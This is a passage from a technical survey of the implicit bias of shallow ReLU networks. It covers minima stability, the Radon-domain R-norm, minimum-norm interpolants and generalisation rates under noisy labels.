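### Why label noise leads to nearly the same fits as weight decay

For a ReLU network with one input and a trained affine term, each hidden unit adds

(wx + b)² + a²(1 + x²)

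to the sum of squared gradients at every data point where it is active. Blanc and colleagues show that a fit cannot minimise the penalty if it switches between convex and concave more often than the data require. (They set the derivative of the ReLU at its kink to zero, since the general theorem does not cover kinks.)

Take two right-facing units with output weights −1 and 1, so that the function bends down and then up, and suppose that only the data point x₀ lies between their kinks. Subtracting the same small term ε(x − x₀) inside both ReLUs leaves the output at x₀ unchanged, because the term is zero there and the second unit is inactive. At data points further right, the two changes cancel in the output. But both hidden outputs are smaller at those points, so the penalty is lower and the original fit was not a minimum.

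Applying such changes to each set of three neighbouring data points makes the function straight, convex or concave in the same gaps as Hanin's procedure does, at least between the second point and the second-to-last. Hanin concludes that the minimisers are exactly the minimum-norm interpolants, but the match is incomplete.

In the example dataset, the unit that bends the linear spline down at x = 1 is active at only one training point, x = 2. If we choose its scale optimally, its penalty depends only on its output there, wherever its kink lies between x = 1 and x = 2. The function can therefore keep rising to 1.5 at x = 1.5 and then fall back to (2, 1) without increasing the penalty, although its total curvature is 4 instead of 3. The penalty can also differ between functions with the same norm. Apart from a constant, the sum of squared gradients is 20.8 for the linear spline and 21.2 for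 the minimum-norm fit with a single kink at −0.5 in the open gap.

Blanc and colleagues trained networks on 12 points. Without label noise, five random starts led to clearly different functions with unnecessary bends. With label noise, ten random starts led to simple fits close to linear interpolation. In another experiment, the length of the learned curve stayed at about 5.2 without noise and fell to about 4.3 with it. Most of that fall happened long after the training loss had become small.

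### Why large steps rule out sharp minima

Near a minimum, the loss along a given direction is roughly ½sz², where z is the distance from the minimum and s is the second derivative. A gradient step replaces z by (1 − ηs)z. If s is larger than 2/η, the factor is below −1, so every step overshoots and ends up further away. The sharpness of a minimum is its largest second derivative in any direction, the top eigenvalue of the Hessian matrix. Gradient descent can stay at a minimum only if

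sharpness ≤ 2/η.

*The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability* (Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry, 2021) turns this limit into a bound on curvature for networks with one input. The loss is half the mean squared error. When the network fits the data exactly, the second derivative of the loss in any direction in weight space is the mean, over the data points, of the squared rate at which the output changes in that direction. Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian, whereas the label-noise penalty is the sum of all the eigenvalues. Since a mean of squares is at least the square of the mean, the sharpness is at least the squared length of the average gradient of the output with respect to the weights.

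The output constant contributes 1 to this squared length. For a right-facing unit with its kink at k, let P be the fraction of the data to the right of k and m the mean of those inputs. The average derivatives with respect to a, w and b are Pw(m − k), aPm and aP. By the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, their squares add up to at least

2|a||w|·P²(m − k)√(1 + m²).

Left-facing units give the same expression for the data to the left. Let g(k) be the smaller of the two values of P²·|m − k|·√(1 + m²). The sharpness is then at least 1 + 2∫|f''|g, and the stability limit becomes

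∫ |f''(x)|·g(x) dx ≤ 1/η − 1/2.

For the example dataset, g is 0.433 at x = 0, 0.288 at x = ±0.5 and 0.045 at x = ±1.5, and g is zero at and beyond the outermost data points. The spike of height 1000 from the first section adds about 4,600 to the left-hand side, so gradient descent can stay at that fit only if the learning rate is below about 0.0002.

The upper bound holds for any initialisation, but training can end at any stable fit below it, not necessarily the one with the smallest weighted curvature. For functions with kinks exactly on data points, Mulayoff and colleagues need a correction term, which is small if the network has far fewer surplus units than data points.

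In the experiments, larger steps gave smoother functions, especially in the middle of the data. With the largest step, the function was flat in the centre but bent strongly outside the data, where g is zero. The sharpness of the trained networks was almost exactly 2/η, a common effect called the edge of stability. Tripling the step size close to a minimum made the loss jump, and training moved to a different, smoother fit.

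### Noisy data with one input

Stability also limits how closely a network can fit noise. Suppose N evenly spaced inputs on a fixed interval have labels with noise of size σ. An exact fit needs slopes of order σN and about N bends, so its total curvature is of order σN². Gradient descent can stay at such a fit only if the learning rate is at most of order 1/(σN²). With an ordinary learning rate, it cannot fit all of the noise.

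*Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies networks with one input. According to *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025), it shows that the generalisation gap, the difference between the error on the training data and on new data, goes to zero as the number of training points, N, grows. On an interval strictly inside the data, the mean squared error falls roughly as N^(−4/5), which is nearly the best possible rate for functions with bounded total curvature.

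Near the edge of the data, g is so small that the function can still bend sharply. Liang and colleagues include this region and find that the squared error of stable minima falls at least as fast as N^(−4/11), up to logarithmic factors. They also show that no method can guarantee a rate better than N^(−1/2) over all functions with a given bound on the weighted curvature. With ten times as much data, the error falls by a factor of about 6 at the rate N^(−4/5), 3 at N^(−1/2) and 2.3 at N^(−4/11).

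### Neural shattering with several inputs

With d inputs, a hidden unit switches on at a hyperplane instead of at a single point. *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks* (2023) extends the stability bound to this case, and shows that some functions violate it at every positive step size. Liang and colleagues extend it further to networks that do not fit the data exactly. If the training loss is L and all inputs lie within distance R of the origin, the right-hand side of the bound becomes

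1/η − 1/2 + (R + 1)·√(2L).

For inputs spread uniformly over a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, the penalty on a unit whose hyperplane is at distance t from the centre is multiplied by a factor that falls like (1 − t)^(d+2) near the edge. At t = 0.9 this is 10⁻³ for d = 1 and 10⁻¹² for d = 10. A unit that is active only in a thin cap at the edge can therefore have very large weights and hardly affect the sharpness. The number of non-overlapping caps of this kind grows exponentially with d, so a network can use units in many of them to fit noise in different places.

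Liang and colleagues call this neural shattering. They prove that the generalisation gap of stable minima still goes to zero, at least as fast as N^(−1/(2d+2)) up to logarithmic factors. In the worst case, though, it shrinks no faster than N^(−2/(d+1)), so with ten inputs (d = 10), halving the gap can take at least 45 times as much data. Weight decay penalises large weights even in units that are rarely active, and for networks that minimise the weight-decay objective, the gap falls at about N^(−1/4) for any d, so 16 times as much data is enough to halve it.

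The difference was clear in networks with 2,048 hidden units trained on 512 noisy samples of a linear function of ten inputs. With a step size of 0.9 and no weight decay, each unit was active on at most about 10% of the data but kept large weights. The mean squared error was about 1.1, close to the noise variance of 1, so the network had essentially memorised the noise. With weight decay and a step size of 0.01, the error was 0.055. Both settings changed, but the smaller step size alone cannot explain the improvement, because it loosens the stability limit.

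### Why the shape of the data matters

*Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* considers data in a ball where the fraction within distance ε of the surface is proportional to ε^α. Data spread evenly over the ball are the case α = 1. For functions with a fixed bound on the weighted curvature, the worst-case gap falls no faster than N^(−2α/(d−1+2α)). With five inputs, this rate is N^(−0.71) for α = 5 but only N^(−0.05) for α = 0.1, where most of the data lie very close to the surface.

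If all the inputs lie exactly on a sphere, stability no longer prevents memorisation. A hyperplane can separate any data point on a sphere from all the others, so a network can use one unit per data point and fit any labels exactly. If the labels are at most D in absolute value, the paper constructs such a network with sharpness at most 1 + (D² + 2)/N. For large N, gradient descent can stay at this fit with any learning rate below 2.

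Data with a simpler structure have the opposite effect. If the inputs come from a mixture of m-dimensional balls inside a much larger space, the gap falls at least as fast as N^(−1/(2m+4)), up to logarithmic factors, and the exponent does not depend on the number of input coordinates. Along a line, a unit can only add a kink at one point, however many coordinates the surrounding space has. Training on data from 20 lines confirmed this, since the error fell at nearly the same rate with 10 coordinates as with 500.

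One experiment used the same network and training procedure on two sets of 50-dimensional inputs, with label noise of variance 1. For inputs on a sphere, most units were active on less than 10% of the data, and the squared error against the noise-free labels was 1.02. For inputs on 20 lines, many units were active on 10% to 40% of the data, and the error was 0.07.

Real images lie only approximately on such simple sets, but the effect still appeared on 30,000 MNIST digits. With labels from the same underlying function, networks quickly fitted the noise when the inputs were random Gaussian vectors, but did not readily fit it for tens of thousands of steps when the inputs were digits. Errors on the digits were largest for images near the outside of the dataset, which a hyperplane can separate from most of the others.

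## Networks with several inputs

With d inputs, a hidden unit computes a·max(0, w·x + b), where x and w are vectors with d entries and w·x is the sum of the products of matching entries. The unit is zero on one side of the hyperplane w·x + b = 0 (a line for two inputs, a plane for three) and changes at a constant rate with distance from it on the other. The kink, which is at a single point when there is one input, now runs along the whole hyperplane.

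The rescaling argument for one input still works. The smallest norm penalty for a unit is |a|‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w, so we can give every hidden weight vector length 1 and add up the absolute output weights. Working out these output weights from the function is harder than with one input. Unless stated otherwise, the norm excludes the hidden biases and the network has a free affine term, now v·x + c.

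### Why the second derivative is not enough

With one input, f''(x) is the total output weight of the units with a kink at x, and only two kinds of unit can have a kink there, one facing each way. With several inputs, creases in every direction can pass through the same point. Let A(w, k) be the density of output weight on units with hidden weight vector w, of length 1, and a crease at w·x = k. The closest counterpart of f'' is the Laplacian Δf, the sum of the second derivatives along the coordinate axes, and

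Δf(x) = ∫ A(w, w·x) dw.

The integral runs over all directions w, so the Laplacian gives only the combined weight of all the creases through x. Upward and downward creases can cancel. For example, x₁² − x₂² bends upwards along one axis and downwards along the other, and its Laplacian is zero everywhere. A penalty on the size of the Laplacian would therefore be zero for this saddle, as it is for a flat plane.

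To find the weight on a single crease, we have to combine information from the whole hyperplane. The Radon transform does this. For each hyperplane, given by its direction w and its offset k from the origin, it integrates a function over that hyperplane:

Rf(w, k) = ∫ f(x) dx over all x with w·x = k.

With two inputs, this is what an X-ray scanner measures in a slice of the body, since each ray gives the total density along one line. We can plot the results with the angle θ of w on one axis and the offset k on the other. A dense spot at (1, 0) affects only the lines through it, whose offsets are k = cos θ, so it appears in the plot as a cosine wave. A spot at (0, 1) gives a sine wave. Any other picture gives a set of overlapping waves of this kind.

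The formula for Δf does the reverse, starting from values A assigned to lines and adding up the values for all the lines through x. In scanner software, this step is called backprojection, and undoing it requires a filter that sharpens the result.

### The penalty of Ongie, Willett, Soudry and Srebro

Ongie and colleagues apply the known inversion formula to Δf and obtain the penalty

γ ∫∫ |R{(−Δ)^((d+1)/2) f}(w, k)| dw dk, with γ = 1/(2(2π)^(d−1)).

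If d is odd, the power of the Laplacian is a combination of ordinary derivatives of order d + 1. If d is even, we define it through the Fourier transform, by multiplying each frequency component by the size of its frequency raised to the power d + 1. An equivalent method for odd d and suitable f is to integrate f over parallel hyperplanes, differentiate the result d + 1 times with respect to the offset, and integrate the absolute value over all offsets and directions.

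For d = 1, a hyperplane is a single point, so the Radon transform gives the function's value at that point. The power of the Laplacian, applied to f, gives −f''. The directions w = 1 and w = −1 each contribute ∫|f''|, and γ is ½, so the penalty is the total curvature, ∫|f''|.

The formula also has to give |a| for a single unit whose hidden weight vector has length 1. With two inputs, the Laplacian of this unit is concentrated on the crease, with mass a per unit length. Its integral along a line that crosses the crease at an angle φ is a/|sin φ|, which would wrongly assign weight to that line as well. The remaining derivative with respect to the offset removes this amount, because it is the same for all parallel lines, and leaves weight only on the crease.

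A ReLU grows without limit, so its integrals over hyperplanes are infinite and the formula does not apply literally. Ongie and colleagues therefore define the penalty through test functions ψ(w, k) with values between −1 and 1, much like the function η used to prove the linear spline optimal. For a single unit, a test function gives a·ψ at the unit's crease, and the largest possible value is |a|. For a finite network whose creases are all different, the penalty is the sum of |a|‖w‖. They prove that this penalty equals the representation cost for every function. In *Representation Costs in Data Science*, Ongie and Parhi recover the same formula from a general theory of such costs. They call the penalty the second-order Radon total variation, while other papers use the name R-norm.

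Without the free affine term, the representation cost has no exact formula as simple as the one for a single input. Ongie and colleagues show that it is at least the larger of P and 2‖g‖, and at most P + 2‖g‖, where P is the penalty and g is the average gradient of f over a very large sphere. The tilted V |x₁| + x₁ attains the lower bound, with a representation cost of 2, the same as |x₁|, just as with one input. Tilting |x₁| along its crease instead gives |x₁| + x₂, which attains the upper bound, with a representation cost of 4.

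### Which functions have finite cost

With one input, the penalty is finite if the function's slope has finite total variation. With more inputs, the penalty involves more derivatives, and the requirements for it to be finite become stricter. Ongie and colleagues show that when the number of inputs d is odd, the penalty is finite if the absolute values of the function and all its derivatives up to order d + 1 have finite integrals.

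One example is a round bump that equals (1 − r²)² at distance r < 1 from the origin and 0 further out. With one input, its total curvature is 6.16. Its R-norm is 46.3 with three inputs and infinite with five. For odd d ≥ 3, the bump (1 − r²)^k has finite R-norm exactly when k ≥ (d + 1)/2. A bump that is infinitely differentiable at its edge, such as exp(−1/(1 − r²)), has finite R-norm for every odd d.

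Multiplying the width of any bump by ε without changing its height divides its norm by ε, whatever the number of inputs. This scaling depends on the order of the derivatives in the norm. Ongie and colleagues point out that with lower-order derivatives the norm would not grow as bumps narrowed, and the minimum-norm fit would be a set of spikes at the data points.

Piecewise-linear functions can also have infinite cost, even very simple ones. With one input, the tent max(0, 1 − |x|) costs 4. The corresponding pyramid with two inputs,

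max(0, 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|),

has infinite cost. Its creases are short segments that stop at the edge of the base, whereas the crease of a hidden unit never stops. A finite network with two or more inputs therefore cannot be zero outside a bounded region unless it is zero everywhere. Networks of growing width can approximate the pyramid, but their norms must grow without limit. (A second hidden layer solves the problem, since it can apply a ReLU to 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|.)

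Ongie and colleagues proved that most piecewise-linear functions on a bounded region have infinite cost, and conjectured that a piecewise-linear function has finite cost only if some finite network computes it exactly. *Piecewise Linear Functions Representable with Infinite Width Shallow ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) proves the conjecture. Infinitely wide networks can therefore represent smooth functions that finite networks can't, but no additional piecewise-linear functions.

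### A finite network is always among the solutions

The penalty is an integral over infinitely many creases, but a training problem that uses it always has a solution with finitely many units. This follows from a representer theorem that Parhi and Nowak proved in 2021, that is, a theorem stating that some solution of an optimisation problem over functions has a particular finite form. Here the problem is to minimise a loss on N data points plus a multiple of the penalty, over all functions with a finite penalty.

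In Ongie and Parhi's version, at least one solution is a network with at most N hidden units plus an affine term. This holds if the loss satisfies mild conditions and the inputs do not all lie on one hyperplane. If they did, the data would not determine the affine term. As with one input, a network with N or more units can therefore reach the same minimum as one of unlimited width.

*Intrinsic dimensionality and generalization properties of the R-norm inductive bias* (Ardeshir, Hsu and Sanford, 2022) lowers the bound for exact interpolation to N − (d + 1) units, or zero if this is negative. The free affine term has d + 1 coefficients, and each lowers the bound by one. With one input, the bound is N − 2, the largest number of kinks in a linear spline through N points.

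A small dataset in the plane shows what the theorem does and does not determine. Let the label be 1 at the origin and 0 at the four points (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). One exact fit is 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|, which costs 4. A single fold along a diagonal is cheaper:

1 − |x₁ + x₂|, which costs 2√2, or about 2.83.

The method of multipliers used earlier for one input shows that no fit costs less. Give the origin the multiplier 2√2 and each of the other points −√2/2. These multipliers add up to zero, and so do the data points weighted by them, so the affine term has no effect. For a unit whose crease passes through the origin and whose hidden weight vector has angle θ, the weighted sum of its outputs is

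−(√2/2)·(|cos θ| + |sin θ|).

This never falls below −1, and it equals −1 only if the crease is one of the two diagonals. If the crease misses the origin, the sum is closer to zero. The multipliers times the labels add up to 2√2, so this is the lowest possible cost, and only functions that bend downwards along the diagonals can reach it. The minimum-norm interpolants are therefore

1 − s|x₁ + x₂| − (1 − s)|x₁ − x₂|, for any s from 0 to 1.

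With the free affine term, one hidden unit is enough for s = 0 or s = 1. Other values of s need two units, the most that the bound N − (d + 1) allows. At (1, 1) the fits predict 1 − 2s, which ranges from −1 to 1.

Parhi (2022), in *Regularizing Neural Networks via Radon-Domain Total Variation*, states the theorem in a form that covers all the solutions. As before, averages of solutions are also solutions. The solutions that are not averages of others are networks with fewer than N units, and every other solution is an average of these networks or a limit of such averages. In the example, the solutions are the two single folds and their averages.

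If infinitely many finite networks are optimal, their averages can be smooth, like the parabola that fits the example dataset between −1 and 0. The theorem also does not determine where the creases are, and training can end at any optimal network.

The power penalty of Nakhleh and Nowak removes some of this freedom. Every network that minimises it has at most N active units, however many inputs and units the network has. This can still be far more than necessary. They cite a 2020 result that some network with 4⌈N/d⌉ units can interpolate the data. For 1,000 points in general position with 100 inputs, that is 40 units, compared with 899 from the bound for minimum-norm fits.

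### Lazy training and polyharmonic splines

If the hidden weights and biases hardly move, the penalty is again a square. Jin and Montúfar show that gradient descent on a wide network selects the interpolant that minimises

∫∫ (R{(−Δ)^((d+1)/2) (f − f₀)}(w, k))² / ζ(w, k) dw dk,

where f₀ is the initial function. The curvature weight ζ now depends on the direction and offset of a crease. It is the density of initial creases there, multiplied by the average squared length of their hidden weight vectors. As with one input, the theorem requires an affine adjustment of the labels, and the error on any bounded region shrinks like 1/√n. The initial distribution must also be symmetric, so that reversing the signs of a unit's hidden weights and bias leaves its probability unchanged.

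The weight is constant if the hidden weight vectors are spread uniformly over all directions with length 1 and the biases are uniform between −B and B, where B is at least the distance of the furthest data point from the origin. The solution then has a closed form:

f(x) − f₀(x) = λ₁‖x − x₁‖³ + … + λ_N‖x − x_N‖³ + u·x + v.

The coefficients λⱼ must add up to zero, and so must the vectors λⱼxⱼ. These constraints and the N interpolation conditions give N + d + 1 linear equations for the same number of unknowns. Functions of this form are called polyharmonic splines. With one input, the formula gives the natural cubic spline.

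For the five points in the plane and a network that starts at zero, symmetry reduces the system to two equations. The solution has λ = 0.707 at the origin, λ = −0.177 at each of the other points, u = 0 and v = 1.707.

| Input | Minimum-norm fits | Polyharmonic spline |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.68 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 to 1 | 0.43 |
| (1, 1) | −1 to 1 | −0.60 |
| (3, 0) | −2 | −3.11 |

The spline is unique and smooth, with a rounded top instead of folds. Unlike a natural cubic spline, which is straight outside the data, it keeps bending even far from any data point. In every direction, training changes output weights only on creases whose offsets lie within the range of the data, but these creases extend to infinity and bend the function there too.

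A kernel method minimises a norm that comes from an inner product, and the squared penalty of lazy training has this structure. The weight-decay penalty does not, as Ongie and colleagues show with two units that have different creases and a penalty of 1 each. The sum and the difference of these units both have a penalty of 2. If the penalty were a norm from an inner product, the squares of these last two values would add up to 4, but they add up to 8. So no kernel can reproduce the weight-decay penalty.

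In a sequel to their work on one input, Heiss and colleagues describe networks with fixed random hidden units without using the Radon transform. They write f as a sum of functions, one for each direction w, that each depend only on w·x. In its simplest form, the penalty is the total of these functions' squared second derivatives, minimised over all ways of splitting f. Statisticians call a model built from a few such functions a generalised additive model, and a wide network corresponds to one with infinitely many directions.

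### Known shapes of minimum-norm fits

Hanin's procedure for one input works because we can change a function in one gap between data points without affecting the others. With several inputs, changing a crease near one data point also changes the function along the rest of the crease. Zeno, Ongie and colleagues (2023), in *How do Minimum-Norm Shallow Denoisers Look in Function Space?*, described the general problem as open. The main exception was the case where the data lie on a single line, which Ergen and Pilanci had solved.

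Zeno and colleagues found further exact solutions for denoisers, networks that receive a noisy version of a data point and should return the clean one. A denoiser has as many outputs as inputs. To make the problem tractable, they require the network to return the clean point everywhere in a small ball around that point, and the balls must not overlap.

If all the clean points lie in a flat subspace, the minimum-norm denoiser ignores the part of the input perpendicular to it, and the output stays within the subspace. If the points lie on one line, the output is constant within each ball and changes linearly between balls.

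For three clean points that form a triangle with an obtuse angle, the solution is a sum of two such functions, one along each of the sides that meet at the obtuse corner. In an example with corners (0, 0), (4, 0) and (−3, 4) and balls of radius 0.5, the obtuse angle is at the origin. Along the side to (4, 0), the output starts to move away from the origin when the input is 0.5 from the origin, and it reaches (4, 0) when the input is 3.5 from the origin. The creases are perpendicular to the side. The denoiser maps the input (2, −1) to (2, 0), which removes its displacement from the side but does not move it to either end. The same construction works for points on any number of rays from a common clean point, as long as every pair of rays forms an obtuse angle.

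If all three angles of the triangle are acute, Zeno and colleagues conjecture that the solution is a sum of three functions, with creases parallel to the sides instead of perpendicular. They prove that this function has minimum norm for an equilateral triangle. Networks trained with weight decay on 100 noisy samples closely matched the predictions for both an obtuse and an acute triangle. They have no conjecture for more than three points with a mixture of acute and obtuse angles. Requiring the right output on a whole ball is also unrealistic with many inputs, since there are often far fewer noisy samples than dimensions.

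In these solutions, the network bends only in a few directions determined by the data. Ardeshir and colleagues show that the minimum-norm solution can instead bend in many directions, even when one is enough for an exact fit. Their dataset is all 2^d points whose coordinates are 1 or −1. The label, called the parity, is the product of the coordinates, so it depends only on whether the number of negative coordinates is even or odd. A zigzag along the main diagonal of the cube therefore fits all the points. This zigzag is a ridge function, meaning it depends on the input only through w·x for a single direction w. The norm of a ridge function is the total curvature of its profile.

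The zigzag has d + 1 values to fit, spaced 2/√d apart, so its slope alternates between √d and −√d, and the total change in slope is 2(d − 1)√d. Ardeshir and colleagues prove that a ridge function in any direction needs a total change in slope of at least d^(3/2)/(2√2) even to stay within ½ of every label.

For even d, a fit with smaller weights can be built from one narrow bump for each corner w of the cube. The bump is centred on the hyperplane w·x = 0 and is zero at all corners not on it. Corners on the hyperplane differ from w in exactly d/2 coordinates, so they all have the same label and a single bump can fit them. Each corner of the cube lies on the same fraction q of these hyperplanes, where q is roughly 0.8/√d. Averaging all the bumps and dividing by q therefore gives the correct label at every corner. If each bump is as wide as the spacing of the corners allows, its weights have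 total size 2√d. The total for the whole network is then at most 2√d/q, which grows only in proportion to d.

With 100 inputs, the zigzag has a norm of 1,980 and any ridge function that fits the data has a norm of at least 353, but the averaged network's norm is at most about 251. A minimum-norm interpolant of these data therefore cannot be a ridge function. Ardeshir and colleagues also show that the norm of any fit must grow at least in proportion to d. The averaged network needs exponentially many units to fit the data exactly, but if small errors are allowed, about d^(3/2) units with randomly chosen directions are enough. Labels that follow a cosine wave along the diagonal give a similar result, as long as the wavelength is not too short.

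No one seems to have since published a counterpart of Hanin's procedure for general data with several inputs. *Minimum-Norm Interpolation in Weighted Variation Spaces* (2026) studies minimum-norm interpolants on a ball as the data points become dense, which concerns the interpolants' accuracy more than their shape between a few given points.

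## How accurate the selected functions are

Whether the selected function predicts well depends on the target, meaning the unknown function behind the labels, and on whether the labels contain noise.

### Exact labels with one input

Suppose the target is L-Lipschitz, meaning that its values at two inputs never differ by more than L times the distance between them, and suppose the labels are its exact values at 1/m, 2/m, …, 1. Hanin proves that a minimum-norm interpolant with free biases and a free affine term is then within 2L/m of the target everywhere between 0 and 1.

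The proof uses the earlier result that a minimum-norm fit is never steeper than the steepest segment of the linear spline. The target changes by at most L times the distance between neighbouring data points, so no segment is steeper than L. The fit is therefore no steeper than L either.

Let x be any input and x′ the nearest data point. The target and the fit agree at x′, and each changes by at most L|x − x′| between x′ and x, so they differ at x by at most 2L|x − x′|. The distance |x − x′| is at most 1/(2m) between data points and reaches 1/m only at x = 0, so the error is at most L/m between data points and 2L/m at the left edge.

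No method can improve on this by more than a factor of 2. Two L-Lipschitz targets can both be zero from the first data point, x = 1/m, onwards, while to the left of it one equals L(1/m − x) and the other equals −L(1/m − x). They give the same labels, so any method returns the same function for both. But they differ by 2L/m at x = 0, so the method's error there is at least L/m for one of them.

If the data points are random, the largest gap is typically about log(m)/m, and Hanin's bound becomes a constant times L·log(m)/m. Smoother targets allow a better bound. If the points are evenly spaced and the target's second derivative is at most K in absolute value, the slopes of neighbouring segments differ by at most K/m, so the fit stays close to the linear spline and the error is at most K/m².

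The natural cubic spline can be steeper than every segment of the linear spline. In the example dataset, its slope reaches −1.18, while the linear spline's slope never exceeds 1 in absolute value.

### Denser data with several inputs

*Minimum-Norm Interpolation in Weighted Variation Spaces*, from November 2026, gives error rates for inputs in a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. Its norm multiplies each unit's output weight by (1 − t)^((d+2)/4), where the hidden weight vector has length 1 and the crease is at offset t from the centre. A unit active only in a small cap at the edge therefore adds little to the norm, just as it adds little to the penalty from large step sizes.

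Let h be the largest distance from any point of the ball to its nearest data point. For ReLU networks and small h, every minimum-norm interpolant has a root-mean-square error of at most C h^(3/4) times the target's norm, where C is a constant. The same rate holds for any interpolant whose norm is within a fixed factor of the target's, so training does not have to reach the exact minimum norm.

The rate cannot be improved if every data point is at least some fixed multiple of h away from the surface. A unit can then be nonzero only in a cap between the data and the surface, so it is zero at every data point. When the unit is scaled to norm 1, its root-mean-square size is of order h^(3/4). If this unit is the target, all the labels are zero and the minimum-norm interpolant is the zero function, so the error is as large as the unit itself.

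This rate is slow because of the caps that need only small weights. With one input and ordinary total curvature, the error is of order h^(3/2), so halving h divides it by 2.8 instead of 1.7. With d inputs, covering the ball takes about h^(−d) points, so reducing h requires much more data as d grows. With ten inputs, halving the worst-case error takes about 10,000 times as much data.

The interpolants' norms can also be used to tell whether the target's norm is finite. If it is, the interpolants' norms never exceed it, and they approach it as the data become dense. Norms that grow without limit therefore mean that the target's norm is infinite. If the interpolants converge to the target while their norms stay bounded, the target's norm must be finite.

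This conclusion is harder to draw from the errors alone. Two units with almost the same crease can nearly cancel, which gives a tiny function with a large norm. The paper's theorem therefore requires both that the creases stay apart and that the errors fall quickly. With one input, about 1/h kinks and a spacing of about h, the errors must fall faster than h². A piecewise-linear function with that many kinks cannot follow a smoothly curved target that closely, so this version of the test never applies to such targets.

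### Fitting noisy labels exactly

Suppose each label is the target's value plus independent random noise. An exact fit reproduces the noise at every data point. More data do not reduce the error this causes, because the noise at the nearest points is as large as before. If the target is zero and the noise has variance σ², the linear spline's value at a fraction t of the way across a gap has variance ((1 − t)² + t²)σ², which averages 2σ²/3 over the gap.

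Mallinar and colleagues (2022) call overfitting benign if the error still approaches the lowest possible value, tempered if it settles at a higher finite level, and catastrophic if it grows without limit or, in classification, if predictions become no better than guessing. *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, by Joshi, Vardi and Srebro, studies minimum-norm interpolants with penalised biases and a free affine term, for inputs drawn uniformly from [0, 1]. It measures error as the average of |f(x) − f*(x)|^p, where f is the fit and f* is the target, and shows that the same fit can be tempered for one value of p and catastrophic for another.

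For 1 ≤ p < 2, this error stays below C/(2 − p) times the average of |noise|^p, where C is a constant, with probability approaching 1 as the number of points grows. The mean absolute error (p = 1) is therefore tempered. For p ≥ 2, the error grows without limit if the target is zero and the noise is Gaussian, so the mean squared error (p = 2) is catastrophic.

Uneven spacing between data points can cause the minimum-norm fit to spike. Suppose four neighbouring points have labels −1, 0, 0 and −1, with a middle gap of length 1 and outer gaps of length ε. The linear spline bends downwards at both inner points. If the spline bends upwards at both outer points, the minimum-norm fit replaces the two downward bends with one by extending the outer segments until they meet at height 1/(2ε). Reducing ε from 1 to 0.01 raises the spike from 0.5 to 50.

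A tall spike occurs only where the gaps on both sides are short. With random inputs, the chance that both are shorter than ε times the typical gap is about ε², so spikes of height around 1/ε contribute about ε^(2−p) to the error. Summing these contributions over ε = ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on gives a finite total only if p is less than 2. At p = 2 the contributions are all equally large, but the smallest ε among N points is typically about 1/√N, so the number of contributions grows only like log N. By this rough estimate, the mean squared error diverges so slowly that going from a thousand to a million points would only double it.

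Joshi and colleagues also find that if the inputs are evenly spaced, a spike can at most double the height of the function, and the error stays bounded for every p. If the inputs are random, the expected error over all training sets is infinite even for p = 1, because the fit extends its first segment to the edge of the interval. The slope of this segment is inversely proportional to the gap between the first two inputs. Training sets where this gap is tiny are rare, but their errors are large enough to make the average infinite.

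With free biases, the upper bounds hold for every minimum-norm interpolant, but the error diverges only for some. The linear spline is then one of these interpolants, and its error stays bounded for every p. Whether the squared error diverges therefore depends on which minimum-norm interpolant training finds.

Other methods that fit noise exactly have a similar problem. According to *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026), minimum-norm kernel regression is inconsistent for a broad set of kernels, so its error does not approach the lowest possible value. *Deep lifts* (2026) gives an error bound for deeper networks that fit a constant fraction of corrupted labels, and this bound also levels off above zero.

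### Flipped labels in classification

The height of a spike does not affect classification, which uses only the sign of the output. With one input, free biases and at least three label changes, a minimum-norm classifier is a straight line between −1 and 1 at every label change, so it crosses zero halfway between the two training points. It does not change sign between consecutive points with the same label. It therefore makes the same predictions as the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each input the label of the closest training point. If all the correct labels are 1 and noise flips each training label with probability p, the fraction of new inputs the classifier gets wrong approaches p as the training set grows.

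Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir (2023), in *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks*, study the same labels with penalised biases and no free affine term, which is the setting gradient flow leads to. For one-dimensional inputs, they prove that the error is of order p at every local minimum of the minimum-norm problem. At other stationary points, they prove only that it lies between constant multiples of p⁵ and √p. The p⁵ bound comes from runs of five flipped labels, which always contain a gap where the output is negative. Overfitting is tempered in all these cases, whatever the width.

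Overfitting can become benign when the input dimension is high. If the inputs lie on a sphere and their dimension is at least of order m², up to logarithmic factors, for m training points, any two of them are almost orthogonal. At a new input, the hidden biases then dominate the output and push it toward the majority label. For small p, the error at a stationary point whose norm is close enough to the minimum falls exponentially with the dimension. The biases are essential to this argument, because without them a network with two hidden units that fits even one label of −1 is wrong on at least half of all inputs.

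Kornowski and colleagues tested intermediate dimensions with 1,000 hidden units and 500 or 2,000 training points. As the dimension grew, the error gradually went from being proportional to p to being nearly zero, but it stayed well above zero for p close to ½. Changing the width from 50 to 3,000 units made little difference. The correct label was the same everywhere in these experiments and theorems, so they do not show how well a network learns a boundary between classes while fitting noise.

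### Weight decay that leaves the noise unfitted

With a larger λ, weight decay no longer fits the noise. Parhi and Nowak (2021), in *Near-Minimax Optimal Estimation With Shallow ReLU Neural Networks*, consider targets on a ball in d dimensions whose representation cost, with free biases and a free affine term, is below a fixed bound. If λ suits the bound and the noise, the mean squared error of the best network under the penalised objective is at most of order

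N^(−(d+3)/(2d+3)),

up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that this is the minimax rate, so no method can guarantee a faster one for all these targets. With one input the rate is N^(−4/5), whereas an exact fit to noisy labels does not converge at all.

A simplified argument explains the exponent. With K well-chosen hidden units, a network can approximate any of these targets with a squared error of order K^(−(d+3)/d). Estimating K units from noisy labels adds an error of order K/N. The two errors balance when K is about N^(d/(2d+3)), which gives the rate above.

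As d grows, the exponent approaches −½ instead of zero. But the constant in front can depend on d, and the target may have to be smoother as d grows for its representation cost to be finite, as with the round bumps in the previous section. Ridge functions avoid this because their representation cost is just the total curvature of their profile. Sums of a few ridge functions also have low representation cost, so the guarantee is most useful for targets that vary in few directions.

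### Why kernel methods need more data

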